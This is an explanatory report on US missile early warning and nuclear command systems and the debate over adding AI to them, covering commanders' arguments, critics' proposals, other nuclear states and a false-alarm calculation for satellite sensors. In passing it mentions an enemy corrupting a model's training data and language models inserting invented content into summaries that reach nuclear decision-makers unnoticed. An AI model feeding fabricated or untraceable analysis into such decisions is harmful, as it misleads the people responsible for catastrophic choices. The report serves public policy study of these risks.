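# Sensor data overload, cyber threats and the military case for AI in early warning and nuclear command systems

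## How do early warning and nuclear command work today?

Early warning systems detect a missile attack while the missiles are in flight. Nuclear command systems carry that warning to a country's leaders, connect the leaders with their advisers, and deliver any order to the forces that hold nuclear weapons. Together, these systems are usually called nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, a term that covers people and procedures as well as equipment. Some American commanders now want to use artificial intelligence in parts of NC3, arguing that sensors produce more data than people can process and that cyber attacks threaten the systems that carry the data. Critics reply that AI would introduce new kinds of failure into a system where one error could be catastrophic.

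The American system has used computers from the start. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) traces the system to a chain of 57 radar stations that the United States and Canada completed around the Arctic Circle in 1957 to detect Soviet bombers. At about the same time, one of the world's first computer networks began linking warning stations with the crews of anti-aircraft missiles and fighters. Also in 1957, the Soviet Union developed an intercontinental missile that the Arctic radars could not detect. The US Air Force completed a set of missile-warning radars in 1961 and added satellites in the 1970s. The system still relies on both.

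### Tactical and strategic warning

Tactical warning is notice that an attack has begun. It comes from sensors that detect missiles in flight, and assessing it mostly means establishing physical facts, namely whether the object is a missile, where it came from and where it will land. Strategic warning is notice that another government may be preparing an attack. It comes from many kinds of intelligence, such as intercepted messages or unusual submarine movements, and depends on judging what that government intends.

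Official usage is less consistent. US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which is responsible for American nuclear forces, issued an instruction on missile warning in 2011, and the Nautilus Institute, a think tank, obtained a redacted copy under freedom of information law. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, quotes the instruction's definition of strategic warning as notice that hostilities "may be imminent", arriving from minutes to more than days ahead and probably from intelligence sources. Elsewhere the instruction uses "strategic" for satellite and radar warning of long-range missiles, which is ordinarily called tactical warning. Newer procedures may have replaced the instruction since 2011, but Hayes argues that the basic design has not changed. Few public documents describe warning crews' work in as much detail.

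### From launch to warning

Suppose another country fires a long-range missile at the United States. Infrared sensors on the Space-Based Infrared System, a group of American warning satellites, detect the intense heat of the rocket's exhaust almost at once. The satellites send their data to ground stations, chiefly one at Buckley in Colorado, where software combines it into a report of an event.

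The STRATCOM instruction divides the work that follows into detection, discrimination and notification. Detection means picking a launch out of a background that includes solar glare and the aurora. Discrimination means working out from the track whether the missile threatens the United States, its forces or its allies. Notification means passing the result to the command centres, from computer to computer or by voice. Computers do most of the calculation in all three. A human operator can release or hold back a report, but under the instruction, failing to release a report of a valid launch is a mission failure.

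Making a detector of this kind more sensitive reduces the number of launches it misses but increases the number of false reports. According to the instruction, the potential for anomalous reports "can never be eliminated". The United States balances these risks differently for different users. Commanders in a war zone face short-range missiles that arrive quickly, so they have chosen what the military calls assured warning, which gives them the fastest possible reports but more false ones. Warning of an attack on North America has to be "unambiguous". The same satellites and ground station serve both, so a fault in them could affect both.

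On the war-zone side, an operator in peacetime has to take two separate actions to release a missile report, as a safeguard against accidental releases. In a crisis or a war, the site commander may reduce this to one action.

The event report goes to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US-Canadian command in Colorado Springs; STRATCOM in Omaha; and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. Warning crews at NORAD and STRATCOM then tell their commanders how confident they are that an attack is under way. The commander of NORAD is formally responsible for assessing an attack on North America. Knight-Boyle (2025) writes in *All the King's Weapons*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists, that word would probably reach the president if the crews' confidence were high enough and other intelligence supported it, especially if the country were already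 in a crisis. The assessment is therefore a human judgement that depends on the political situation as well as the sensor data. The same infrared track could be read as either a test or an attack, depending on how tense relations are at the time.

### Confirmation by radar

Minutes later, the missile comes within range of ground-based radars. Five of the main sites are in Greenland, the United Kingdom, Alaska, California and Massachusetts. The radars track the missile in mid-flight and estimate its launch and impact points, and software compares their data with data from the satellites.

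The military term for this cross-check is dual phenomenology, which means confirming an attack with two independent types of sensor that work on different physical principles. Both would be wrong about the same event only if two unrelated things went wrong together. Sunlight reflecting off high cloud might resemble a rocket plume to an infrared sensor, but it returns no radar echo. A radar fault might create a phantom track, but no satellite would have recorded a matching launch.

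That protection has limits. The sensors are independent, but their data passes through shared processing centres, where a single fault could corrupt both streams. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. As Knight-Boyle points out, even two accurate sensors cannot tell a nuclear warhead from a conventional one on a missile that can carry either. Crews would probably also be unable to predict the target of a hypersonic glide vehicle, which manoeuvres after leaving its rocket. And a president could order a launch on the satellite report alone, before any radar data arrived.

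### The conference and the order

While the sensors gather data, officers set up a conference call. Knight-Boyle interviewed Robert Kehler, a former STRATCOM commander, and Greg Weaver, a former official on the Joint Staff, and both described a formal procedure. Advisers join first and try to establish what is happening. More senior people join next, followed by the president if the situation calls for it. In a massive surprise attack, the STRATCOM commander or the officer in charge at the Pentagon centre would probably bring the president in immediately. The call starts as an emergency conference and becomes a nuclear decision conference, with its own rules for selecting and authenticating an order, once the president wants to discuss nuclear options. People make the judgements at this stage and use the equipment to communicate.

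Military planners develop the options over years, matching weapons to targets under guidance from the president. Lawyers review the results, and a simplified menu goes into the briefcase that an officer carries near the president at all times. The president may choose from the menu, ask for something else or do nothing. STRATCOM can plan a small new strike fairly quickly during a crisis, but a large one with new objectives would take too long.

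To give an order, the president reads a code from a card. The code proves the president's identity but does not unlock any weapons. The Pentagon centre then converts the order into an encrypted message, reportedly about 150 characters long. The message contains the chosen plan, the launch time, and the codes that authenticate the order and unlock the weapons. Crews check the message against codes they keep in a safe.

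Five two-officer crews together control each squadron of fifty land-based missiles. The crews enter the number of the plan, their computers aim the missiles, and the officers turn their keys at the set time. Two crews are enough to launch, so the other three could not prevent it by refusing. Launching from a submarine reportedly takes four people. Nobody can recall or disarm a missile after launch.

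At the launch end of the chain, computers encrypt, transmit and aim, while people authenticate the order and carry it out. The locks and double checks work well against accidental or unauthorised launch, but much less well against a genuine order based on a mistaken warning, because a launch crew underground has almost no way of knowing why an order came.

### Who decides, and when

Only the president can order the use of American nuclear weapons. The National Security Council adopted this principle, now called sole authority, in 1948. The president may consult advisers but does not have to follow their advice. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) on command of nuclear forces, the military advisers must transmit and implement the president's order. Officers have a legal duty to refuse an unlawful order, though in practice only those at the command centre,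 and probably the STRATCOM commander, would know enough to judge whether it was lawful. The rule began partly as a safety measure, and Dumbacher notes in *Who Can Start Nuclear War* that it helps keep rogue commanders from launching on their own. It also means that everything the sensors and crews produce has to reach the president in a usable form.

That matters most for launch under attack, which means firing nuclear weapons after warning of an attack but before the attacking warheads arrive. Knight-Boyle and many others call much the same thing launch on warning. The idea dates from the Cold War. Missiles in silos are at fixed locations, so a large attack could destroy many of them. Planners therefore wanted the Soviet Union to believe that the missiles would be launched before its warheads landed. Experts estimate that a president would have less than ten minutes to decide.

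How far the United States depends on this option is in dispute. The Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* states that the country keeps the capability but "does not rely on a launch-under-attack policy", because it has built its forces to withstand a first strike. It adds that in the most plausible scenarios there would be time for full deliberation. Knight-Boyle cites William Perry, a former defense secretary, and Tom Collina, who argue instead that the existing posture pushes a president towards launching. Missiles on high alert that an attack could destroy create pressure to launch them before they are lost. Both accounts can be true, because whatever the stated policy, a president who has the option may face the choice with only warning data to go on.

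The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review is the work of a previous administration. In March 2026 Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told senators that there would be no new posture review and that the 2018 one was sufficient, as Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in *U.S. Won't Update Nuclear Posture Review*. By August, according to the Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026), Colby was leading a less formal strategy review. The 2022 review promised a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions, and the Trump administration repeated that commitment in May 2026, as the Arms Control Association notes in *Engaging the Younger Generations*. Because the commitment includes "informing" the president's decisions, it covers early warning as well as the launch decision.

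### A system of more than 200 systems

NC3 comprises many systems, and there seems to be no firm public count of them. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) on NC3, published in May 2025, includes an estimate of 204 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. The January 2026 edition, *Defense Primer* (2026), gives 250. The increase over those eight months probably owes more to how people count than to new equipment. The Air Force alone owns over 100 of the systems, according to Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*. Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, adds that a far larger number of conventional sensors and networks feed into the nuclear systems or could do so.

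Cortino and Murphy sort these systems into sensors, communications, command posts and the weapons themselves. The parts differ greatly in age. The infrared satellites were first launched in 2011, replacing a design from the 1970s. The flying command post that would take over if an attack destroyed the Pentagon centre is a modified Boeing 747, and its original version also dates from the 1970s. Cortino and Murphy write that one of the four aircraft is always airborne, while Knight-Boyle writes that one is always ready to take off within minutes. The aircraft that relays orders to submarines is a converted Boeing 707 that the Navy first received in 1989.

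Ageing buildings have also caused problems. Hayes quotes Kehler's Senate testimony about STRATCOM's old headquarters, where burst water pipes caused significant outages in the winter of 2010–11 and worn-out fans had been catching fire about once a month. STRATCOM moved to a new command centre in 2018, but the Missouri River flooded much of the base less than a year later.

The military added these pieces over decades, under separate programmes, and Cortino and Murphy describe the result as a patchwork. The Pentagon is now replacing many of the pieces. The Congressional Budget Office puts the cost of sustaining and modernising NC3 at $154 billion from 2025 through 2034. Because the system is a patchwork, there is no single place to install AI and no single decision about whether to do so. Software could go into the satellite ground station, a radar's maintenance schedule or the slides that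 a STRATCOM briefer shows the president, and the danger would be very different in each.

### Three things called AI

"AI" can refer to at least three kinds of software, which explains much of the apparent conflict between two September 2025 publications on nuclear command. Mishra and Reiner (2025) wrote in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* that automation and AI had been integral to nuclear weapons systems for decades. Shanahan found no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems.

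The oldest type of system is rule-based automation. Programmers write explicit instructions, such as to report a launch if a heat source of a certain brightness moves in a certain way. The same input always gives the same output, so engineers can trace an error to the rule that caused it. Mishra and Reiner put today's missile-warning software in this category. The software identifies a launch and its trajectory, then passes the result to people for validation. Nuclear planners have historically preferred this type of system because they can inspect it and predict its behavior.

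Machine learning software adjusts itself to fit a large set of examples instead of following rules written by programmers, and it can pick up patterns that no programmer could have specified. Mishra and Reiner discuss Pathfinder, a data-fusion tool NORAD already has, under the heading of machine learning. What such software learns depends on its examples, and real nuclear attacks provide none. It may also need retraining if its surroundings change.

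Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and similar products, are also built with machine learning, but their job is to produce text. They summarise reports, answer questions and draft analyses, sometimes with invented content. They are best suited to strategic warning and staff work. Shanahan worries that their output will reach nuclear decision-makers indirectly. An analyst far outside the nuclear chain could use one to condense intelligence, and the summary could feed into a larger assessment read by people who are weighing nuclear options and do not know that a model was involved. AI agents, which carry out tasks across several systems with little supervision, would make the model's involvement harder to trace.

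Even careful writers blur the boundaries between these kinds of software. Mishra and Reiner list expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's judgement, as an example of deterministic software, but later describe them as using machine learning and improving with experience. The distinction matters because evidence about one kind of software may not apply to another. Sixty years of rule-based warning software cannot show that a learned model would be reliable, and a language model's invented citation is not evidence about whether a trained classifier can tell a rocket plume from sunlight. The problems raised by false alarms, cyber attack, human oversight and testing also depend on the kind of software a proposal involves.

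### Russia and China

Much less is publicly known about Russia and China, the other two large nuclear powers. Russia inherited a warning system of the same general design from the Soviet Union, with infrared satellites and large ground radars. China's system is newer and still growing. *Pentagon drafts new nuclear strategy weighing tactical weapons against Russia, China* (bne IntelliNews) cites outside analysts who think the faster warning and command systems China is developing could support launch on warning for missiles in silos. If they are right, China is moving towards an option that the United States has had for decades. Neither Russia nor China has published anything like the STRATCOM instruction, so accounts of how their crews divide the work with computers are largely guesswork.

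More is known about what each country tells the others about its launches. Advance notice helps a warning crew to recognise a test. Russia says it remains committed to exchanging missile launch notifications with the United States, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). China reportedly gave Washington little notice before it tested a submarine-launched missile in July 2026. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have not agreed to an American proposal that they all notify one another of launches, though on November 19 the American, Russian and Chinese leaders promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks.

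## What is the military argument for AI, and who disputes it?

General Anthony Cotton, then the commander of STRATCOM, made a widely quoted case for AI in nuclear command on October 28, 2024. He was speaking in Omaha to people who build and run computer networks for American intelligence, and he asked for their help. STRATCOM published the transcript as *2024 Department of Defense Intelligence Information System worldwide conference keynote address* (Cotton, 2024).

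The speech covers a lot of ground, from North Korean troops to wearable devices, and Cotton never laid out the argument in steps. Put in order, it runs roughly like this:

1. Sensors and other sources produce more data than people can process in time.
2. Cyber attack and other threats endanger the systems that carry the data and the orders.
3. Leaders would have little time to decide in a nuclear crisis.
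4. Rivals are adopting AI, and the United States would lose an advantage by falling behind.
5. Warning and command therefore need AI to analyse information and support decisions, while people keep the decision itself.

### What Cotton said

The speech supports some of these steps better than others. Cotton said that AI would improve decisions by "processing vast amounts of data", which is a weaker claim than saying people cannot cope with the volume. The stronger claim comes from a news report, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI ‘Will Enhance’ Nuclear Command and Control, Says STRATCOM Boss*, which lists "an overwhelming flow of sensor data" among the things driving the need for AI, alongside growing threats and cybersecurity. That is the reporter's summary, and "sensor data" does not appear in the transcript.

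Cotton's own complaints about data were more mundane. He said STRATCOM struggled to use the data it had because formats were incompatible and new systems waited a long time for "authority to operate", the security approval required to run on a military network. Staff still entered data by hand, and agencies treated data as their own property instead of sharing it. A common file format would ease the incompatibility without AI. Cotton also said AI needs shared, accessible data before it can work, so this part of the speech is more about preparing for AI than about why STRATCOM needs it.

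Cotton's link between AI and cybersecurity is also loose. Cotton called cybersecurity the "linchpin" of technological superiority and wanted engineers to build it into every new system and retrofit it to the old ones. In the next sentence, Cotton described AI as a "force multiplier" for "meeting these goals" but did not explain how it would protect a network.

The arguments about time pressure and rivalry were plainer. STRATCOM was developing "human-led decision support tools" for "complex, time-sensitive scenarios" while facing two major nuclear rivals at once. One of them, China, would probably have 1,000 warheads by 2030. Cotton said of the country's adversaries that "we're ahead of them" in AI and that the United States had to extend its lead.

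Cotton was firm about the limit in the conclusion, saying "we must never allow artificial intelligence to make those decisions for us". Some press reports, including Breaking Defense's *AI has role to play in protecting American nuclear C2 systems* (2024) and the Air & Space Forces Magazine article, make it appear that Cotton wants a human in the loop in order to "maximize the adoption" of AI. STRATCOM's transcript has a full stop after "loop", and the words about adoption begin the next sentence, which is about organising the command around data. The transcript makes better sense, and in that version Cotton does not present human control as a means to faster adoption.

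Cotton also asked for research into three risks. The first was "cascading effects", where an error by one AI model feeds into other systems that rely on it. The second was "emergent and unexpected behaviors", which nobody designed or foresaw. The third was the "indirect integration" of AI into nuclear decisions, which is close to Shanahan's worry about machine-written summaries. Critics raise much the same risks but differ with Cotton on timing. He wanted the research to go on while STRATCOM developed the tools, and did not make deployment wait for the results.

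### Correll's version

Navy Admiral Richard Correll succeeded Cotton in 2025 and kept the emphasis on technology. On taking command, he talked of turning "data advantage" into "decision advantage", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New STRATCOM Boss Stresses Deterrence in ‘Tech-Saturated’ World* (2025).

STRATCOM's descriptions of its use of AI have become steadily more definite. In 2024 Cotton said that the command was developing AI tools. In 2025 he told the Senate that it "will use" AI and machine learning to speed up decisions, in testimony quoted by Peters (2026) in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*. In March 2026 Correll told a House subcommittee in his posture statement, the commander's annual written account to Congress, that AI and machine learning "are now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission" because they help to interpret "vast data streams".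 Kimball (2026), in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, cites the passage as a sign of how quickly AI is entering nuclear operations. It may be, but STRATCOM's mission includes a great deal of planning and intelligence work, and Correll did not say there that machine learning was used in the warning chain or in the transmission of orders. He also tied the change to a Pentagon-wide initiative to create an "AI-first" workforce, which is not specific to nuclear weapons.

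In August 2026 Correll addressed the same series of conferences that Cotton had, this time in Tampa. GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander* reports five "threat vectors" from the speech:

| Threat | What Correll described |
|---|---|
| Cyberspace | Adversaries probing for ways to exploit, disrupt or destroy information networks |
| Space | Jamming of satellites, and missiles that can destroy them |
| Electromagnetic spectrum | Jamming and deception aimed at sensors and communications |
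| New missiles | Hypersonic gliders, cruise missiles and weapons that travel through orbit |
| Supply chain and infrastructure | Tampering with hardware, software and firmware |

The list varied slightly. Exchange Monitor's *STRATCOM commander mentions national labs as one of five threat factors* reports that the fifth item in Correll's first public address as commander was the national laboratories.

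This is a fuller account of the dangers than Cotton gave, but it complicates the argument about data overload. Jamming and attacks on satellites would leave a warning crew with too little information, and deception would give it false information. A tool that quickly sifts large volumes of good data may not help in either case. Tampering with software threatens AI as much as it threatens anything else on the network. New missiles fit the case for AI best, since Correll argued that they require warning systems that share data across classification levels. However, sharing data is a separate step from analysing it with AI.

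Correll said rivals could use advanced AI to support their targeting "in ways that compress decision timelines and increase escalation risks", as quoted in Breaking Defense's *‘No such thing as a regional conflict anymore,’ STRATCOM chief says* (2026). Cotton had treated the shortage of time as a fact about nuclear crises, but Correll sees AI as both a partial cause of the shortage and a remedy for it.

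Correll claimed that the first nation to harness AI fully and responsibly "will have a profound, possibly existential advantage". The claim covered sensing, analysis, planning, logistics, and command and control, which is most of what armed forces do. It gives little indication of how much of the advantage would come from warning of a nuclear attack. Like Cotton, Correll said that AI would not replace people in key decisions. He admitted that the United States was "not where we need to be yet" in putting new technology to use, partly because agencies keep intelligence to themselves.

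### Automation or machine learning?

If the premises about data and time are true, machines must do some of the work, but it does not follow that they must use machine learning, let alone large language models.

Rule-based software already performs much of the work of early warning. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, calls existing systems "semi-automated" and treats AI as a possible addition. A broad definition of AI can hide the difference between the two. At the *PONI Live Debate*, held on this question by the Washington think tank CSIS, the moderator defined AI as a machine-based system that can "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions" towards objectives set by people. Software from the 1970s that predicted an impact point would seem to qualify. By that definition, nuclear command needs AI but has had it for decades, so the need doesn't show what to buy next.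 If AI means only software that learns from examples, the claim that nuclear command needs it would call for a real change and require separate evidence.

To supply that evidence, a supporter would have to name a task that crews and their present software do poorly, then show that a learned model does it better than more staff, shared data formats or improved rules would. The answer could differ between tasks. Engineers can write down much of the physics of a missile's flight, but nobody can list in advance every sign that a government is preparing for war. Correll said that AI could flag signs of change long before a human analyst would spot them, and learning from examples has an obvious appeal for that task. However, the task belongs to strategic warning, and success there would not justify putting a learned model in the satellite ground station.

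### Which uses people accept

Supporters and critics of military AI disagree about its role in the work that comes before a nuclear launch order. Despite occasional proposals for an automated response system, almost all of them agree that people should decide whether to launch. *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes automated retaliation as "highly risky" and advises against it.

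Many analysts accept AI for some functions and reject it for others. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), in the Texas National Security Review, finds promise in using AI for planning and for predicting when equipment will need maintenance, provided that people still exercise judgement in critical decisions. Agahi comes closer to the commanders' position, accepting that analysts may struggle to process the growing volume of satellite and radar data in a crisis. He suggests that AI could help them sort real launches from false alarms or notice that a sensor has failed. But Agahi distinguishes detecting a launch from deciding whether it is a threat, which depends on political and military context that AI may lack. A confident AI assessment could still sway the people who read it.

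Robert Peters of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, would use AI for that sort of political judgement. He imagines American planners asking a model how China would react if the United States destroyed a naval base on the island of Hainan with conventional weapons. In his made-up figures, the model might give a 68% chance of large conventional attacks on American bases in Guam and Japan, a 20% chance of no response, a 10% chance of a nuclear strike on the base in Guam and a 2% chance of one on Hawaii. In a second scenario, China has already used a nuclear weapon, and the president wants a nuclear response that will not widen the war. A commander has the model estimate which strike would be most likely to end the conflict and which would be most likely to provoke a full-scale attack.

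In both cases the model would be a "single input" and people would decide. Peters concludes that if AI models can predict an adversary's response better than people can, "it's irresponsible not to use them". But that condition is hard to check. Peters describes these situations as largely unprecedented, so there is no record to show whether a 2% risk of a strike on Hawaii is really 2%, or 10%. Human advisers have no such record either, but an adviser who says "I think it unlikely" does not give the president a falsely precise number. Peters's proposal also has little to do with an excess of sensor data, so it would need a separate justification even if every claim about overload were true.

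Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, set out a much more restrictive position at a meeting of Nobel laureates in Italy in July 2026. He wants AI that assists early warning to stay physically disconnected from launch authority. He also wants to keep AI out of the selection of targets for nuclear war plans, and out of "adaptive" targeting, which means choosing new targets after a nuclear war has begun. His position would forbid Peters's second scenario but not AI in early warning, since there would be no need to keep such software disconnected if none existed. Kimball and the commanders are therefore closer on early warning than their language suggests, and furthest apart on software that proposes what to do.

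Kimball argues that AI could do harm in several ways without ever giving an order. Speed could weaken human oversight of the plans as well as the final decision. Leaders under stress might trust a computer's advice over their own judgement. An enemy might corrupt a model's training data. Most of these are predictions about how people and software would behave, and they need testing as much as the commanders' premises do.

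Cotton and Kimball disagree about the closer integration of conventional and nuclear capabilities, which Cotton counted among the benefits of AI and Kimball counts among the dangers. If one network served both kinds of force, an enemy that hacked it to blunt a conventional attack might seem to be targeting the nuclear arsenal, and might provoke a nuclear response it did not expect.

Other writers focus on procedure and ask for review before deployment. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* calls for a standard way to evaluate each use, with stricter oversight where a failure could lead directly to escalation. STRATCOM, several Pentagon offices and the agency that maintains American warheads would write the framework. Because these are largely the organisations that would use the software, the review would be systematic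 but not independent. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, goes further and asks for independent audits, along with regular reports from military officials on their use of AI in nuclear operations. Researchers at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) suggest that governments draw red lines around both the extent and the type of AI in nuclear systems, which would at least force governments to specify which kind of software they mean.

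Shanahan's position is harder to classify, and both Peters and Kimball quote it. Peters cites with approval Shanahan's judgment that the risks of greatly speeding up nuclear decisions, or of reducing human involvement in a launch, probably outweigh the benefits. Kimball quotes Shanahan on the "false confidence" that an AI-assembled picture of events could give leaders. Both can draw on Shanahan, who objects to haste and the loss of human involvement but leaves open many slower, more modest uses of AI.

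### The argument from competition

Competition with rivals can also make adopting AI seem urgent, even when the direct benefits are uncertain. Sutton (2026), the Pentagon's head of cyber policy, told a House committee in April that "first movers" in AI would gain an advantage over "fast followers". GovCIO Media's *U.S. Faces New Era of AI-Driven Conflict with China* reports that Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands American forces in the Indo-Pacific, has said AI can bring "decision superiority" over China.

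Sutton was talking about cyber operations and Paparo about deterring and fighting a war in general. In both, the quicker side can often win outright. Nuclear deterrence depends mainly on being able to retaliate after an attack, and a Chinese warning system that worked twice as fast would not make American submarines any easier to destroy. AI that helped China find the submarines would be a serious threat, but the remedy would be to hide them better, and AI in an American warning centre would do little to help. Correll's point about compressed timelines is a better link between rivals' AI and American warning, because defenders have less time to recognise an attack if an enemy can plan and carry it out faster. Even so, other measures could make up for the lost time, such as forces that do not need to launch quickly.

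The argument applies equally to China. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026), a survey for SIPRI, describes a 2018 report in which Chen and Zhu of Tsinghua University worried about American technology for tracking the mobile missile launchers that China relies on to retaliate. They feared that leaders who doubted their ability to strike back would feel more pressure to strike first, and that an arms race could force countries to deploy unsafe AI. Chinese military researchers follow American systems closely, and each country's advances give the other a reason to hurry. Such a race would put the most strain on Correll's condition that the winner must harness AI "responsibly".

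It is uncertain how far rivals have put AI into nuclear command. Kimball writes that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries are "racing" to do so and concludes, contrary to Correll, that they should negotiate limits. SIPRI's researchers are more cautious in its 2026 Yearbook. They believe that AI in nuclear command is limited to support functions such as maintenance and monitoring, though they see growing uncertainty about its role, according to The News' *Nuclear disarmament era in reverse* (2026).

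### What other nuclear-armed states have said

Saalman ranks China a "distant second" to the United States in official coverage of AI and nuclear weapons. A November 2025 Chinese government white paper mentions building up early warning, command and control, and rapid response, but most detail about China's command system comes from outside analysts and Chinese academics.

Those academics are divided along similar lines to the American debate. Zhang, at Dalian Maritime University, argued in 2022 that AI could reduce the chance of a misjudgement by making early warning more reliable. Chen and Zhu, despite their worries, also thought that better reconnaissance could steady relations between countries that distrust one another, by giving leaders more credible information. Lu, a specialist in cyberspace governance, warned that leaders in an emergency might doubt the advice of a system whose workings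 they could not see. Saalman points out that such writing draws heavily on Western sources. Its resemblance to the American debate is therefore weak evidence that Chinese commanders have reached the same views independently, and none of this writing is official policy.

In 2024, China joined the United States in affirming human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but its 2025 white paper returned to the vaguer phrase "relevant weapons systems". The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that Xi Jinping called for AI to stay "under human control" at a White House summit in September 2026, while Donald Trump resisted new curbs. Kimball had urged the two leaders to open talks on AI in nuclear systems. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two leaders agreed on a channel for AI-related incidents and on faster work on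 military crisis communications.

Russia's position is known mostly from general statements. In a report for the 2026 review of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, quoted by Kimball, Russia describes the decisive role of human judgement in nuclear matters as an "immutable constant". That position would still allow a warning centre to use machine learning extensively, as long as a person made the final judgement.

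In 2022, Britain, France and the United States signed a joint paper promising human control over actions "critical to informing and executing" nuclear decisions. Like the American pledge, the paper covers warning and advice, but it does not specify how much of that work a machine may do. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI–nuclear nexus* (2025) notes that governments have not agreed on what "human control" means, which makes it easier for them all to support the principle.

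India has said even less. A 2022 report from its Department of Defence Production covers many military uses of AI, including command systems and autonomous weapons, but Saalman found that the word "nuclear" does not appear in it. Retired Indian officers have called for human oversight and more openness, but they do not speak for the government. Any evidence that Cotton and Correll have about how other countries use AI in nuclear command is probably classified, and outsiders cannot check it.

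## Is there more sensor data than people can handle?

Missile-warning satellites have always produced far more data than people could look at. Warning crews cope because software screens the data first and passes on only what might be a missile. Whether the data overwhelms people therefore depends on how much work the software leaves them. The commanders' complaint is much more convincing in strategic warning, where the software leaves people a great deal to do, than in tactical warning, where it leaves very little.

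### What one sensor produces

A hypothetical infrared satellite sensor with 16 million pixels, each read once a second, would produce about 1.4 trillion readings a day. At two bytes each, that is roughly 2.8 terabytes.

Suppose the software mistakes noise for a possible missile only once in a billion readings. If the noise follows a normal distribution, this means ignoring anything less than six standard deviations above the background. The sensor would still produce about 1,400 false detections a day, or nearly one a minute.

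No crew could work like that, but simple rules get rid of most of these errors. A rocket stays hot for minutes, while random noise in a pixel is usually gone a second later. The software could report a detection only if a second one follows in the next reading, within a patch of 100 pixels around the first. The chance of noise producing that second detection is 100 in a billion, or one in ten million. This rule would cut the 1,400 false detections a day to about one every twenty years.

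Engineers can also use such a rule to look for fainter objects. If they lower the threshold until one reading in a million is wrong, the sensor makes 1.4 million false detections a day. Requiring three detections in a row, each in the patch around the last, reduces that to about one every ten weeks but adds a two-second delay.

The calculation assumes that errors are random and unrelated, but many are neither. A large fire or sunlight on high cloud can persist from one reading to the next and pass the test. Programmers need further rules about motion, brightness and location to exclude these, and some events will remain ambiguous. The crew then has to judge a few odd events, which is different from having too many to look at. Machine learning might help with that judgment, but the volume of raw data is not evidence that it would.

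### From a few satellites to hundreds

The United States has long relied on a small number of warning satellites about 22,000 miles up, each constantly watching the same part of the Earth. The Space Development Agency, set up in 2019, is now building a large network in low orbit. It buys satellites in batches about every two years, and each satellite lasts about five years. The fullest public account of this network is *Missile Warning Satellites* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which examines federal programmes for Congress.

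| System | Orbit | In orbit, late 2026 | Planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space-Based Infrared System | High | 6, plus sensors on 4 other satellites | No more |
| Next-Generation Overhead Persistent Infrared | High and polar | None | 4 |
| Medium-orbit warning satellites | Medium | None | 24 to 36 |
| Low-orbit tracking satellites | Low | 8 demonstrators | 158 in the first three operational batches |
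| Low-orbit relay satellites | Low | About 84, plus demonstrators | 316 in the first two operational batches |

The Cipher Brief reports that about three of the 23 satellites from an even older generation remain in orbit, and perhaps one of those still works.

The planned totals make the growth in sensors look larger than it is. GAO counts 616 satellites in the first three operational batches of the low-orbit network, but only about a quarter of them would look for missiles, while the rest relay data. The first batch has 126 relays, 28 tracking satellites and four missile-defence demonstrators, according to Spaceflight Now's *New U.S. military satellite constellation takes shape with first launch*. The total may keep rising. Dinner (2026) reports in *Space Force orders 36 more Golden Dome missile-tracking satellites, for $1.75 billion* that the SDA ordered another 36 tracking satellites in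 July for the Golden Dome missile-defence project.

Almost all of this growth is still to come. Lockheed Martin completed the first of the new high-orbit satellites in January 2026, and GAO's annual review of weapons programmes expected a launch no earlier than October. Outrocket's launch-tracking page *USSF-57* now lists the launch for 2027 on a Vulcan rocket. A launch failure has since grounded Vulcan, according to Aviation Week's *ULA’s Vulcan Rocket Is Grounded For Third Time*. The first medium-orbit satellites have slipped to May 2027. In low orbit, the SDA was already 13 months late when it told GAO it would begin launching operational tracking satellites in May 2026 at the earliest. Outrocket's *SDA Tranche 1 Tracking Layer A* lists a launch of seven satellites for the first half of 2027.

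These dates weaken the claim of overload, at least for missile warning. The last of the six high-orbit satellites went up in August 2022. When Cotton made the case for AI in October 2024, the operational warning satellites were the same as two years earlier, and the only additions were demonstration satellites. Other sources of intelligence may well have grown in that time, and Cotton may have had those in mind. But the claim that new warning satellites will overwhelm the crews is a forecast.

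This forecast is also hard to check. The Pentagon publishes the number and cost of its satellites, but there seems to be no public figure for how much data the warning satellites send to the ground. As a rough guide to scale, six of the imaginary sensors would make about 8,300 spurious detections a day, and 158 would make about 218,000. Requiring two detections in a row would reduce the larger fleet's total to about eight a year. Checking each of those against a second satellite would remove nearly all of them, if they came from random noise.

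The low-orbit satellites will do much of this work before any data reaches the ground, and no step in the planned sequence GAO describes requires a person to look at an image. A processor on the satellite will search the raw images for possible missiles and join successive detections into a track, which records the object's position, motion and brightness. It will then convert the track into a standard message and transmit it. Software on the ground will combine tracks from several satellites and send the result to military users.

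### Why new missiles need more sensors

A ballistic missile is fairly easy to track. Its rocket burns brightly for a few minutes, and then the warhead coasts under gravity. Software can use the missile's position and speed when the engine stops to calculate roughly where the warhead will land, so a few satellites that detect the burn can do most of the tracking.

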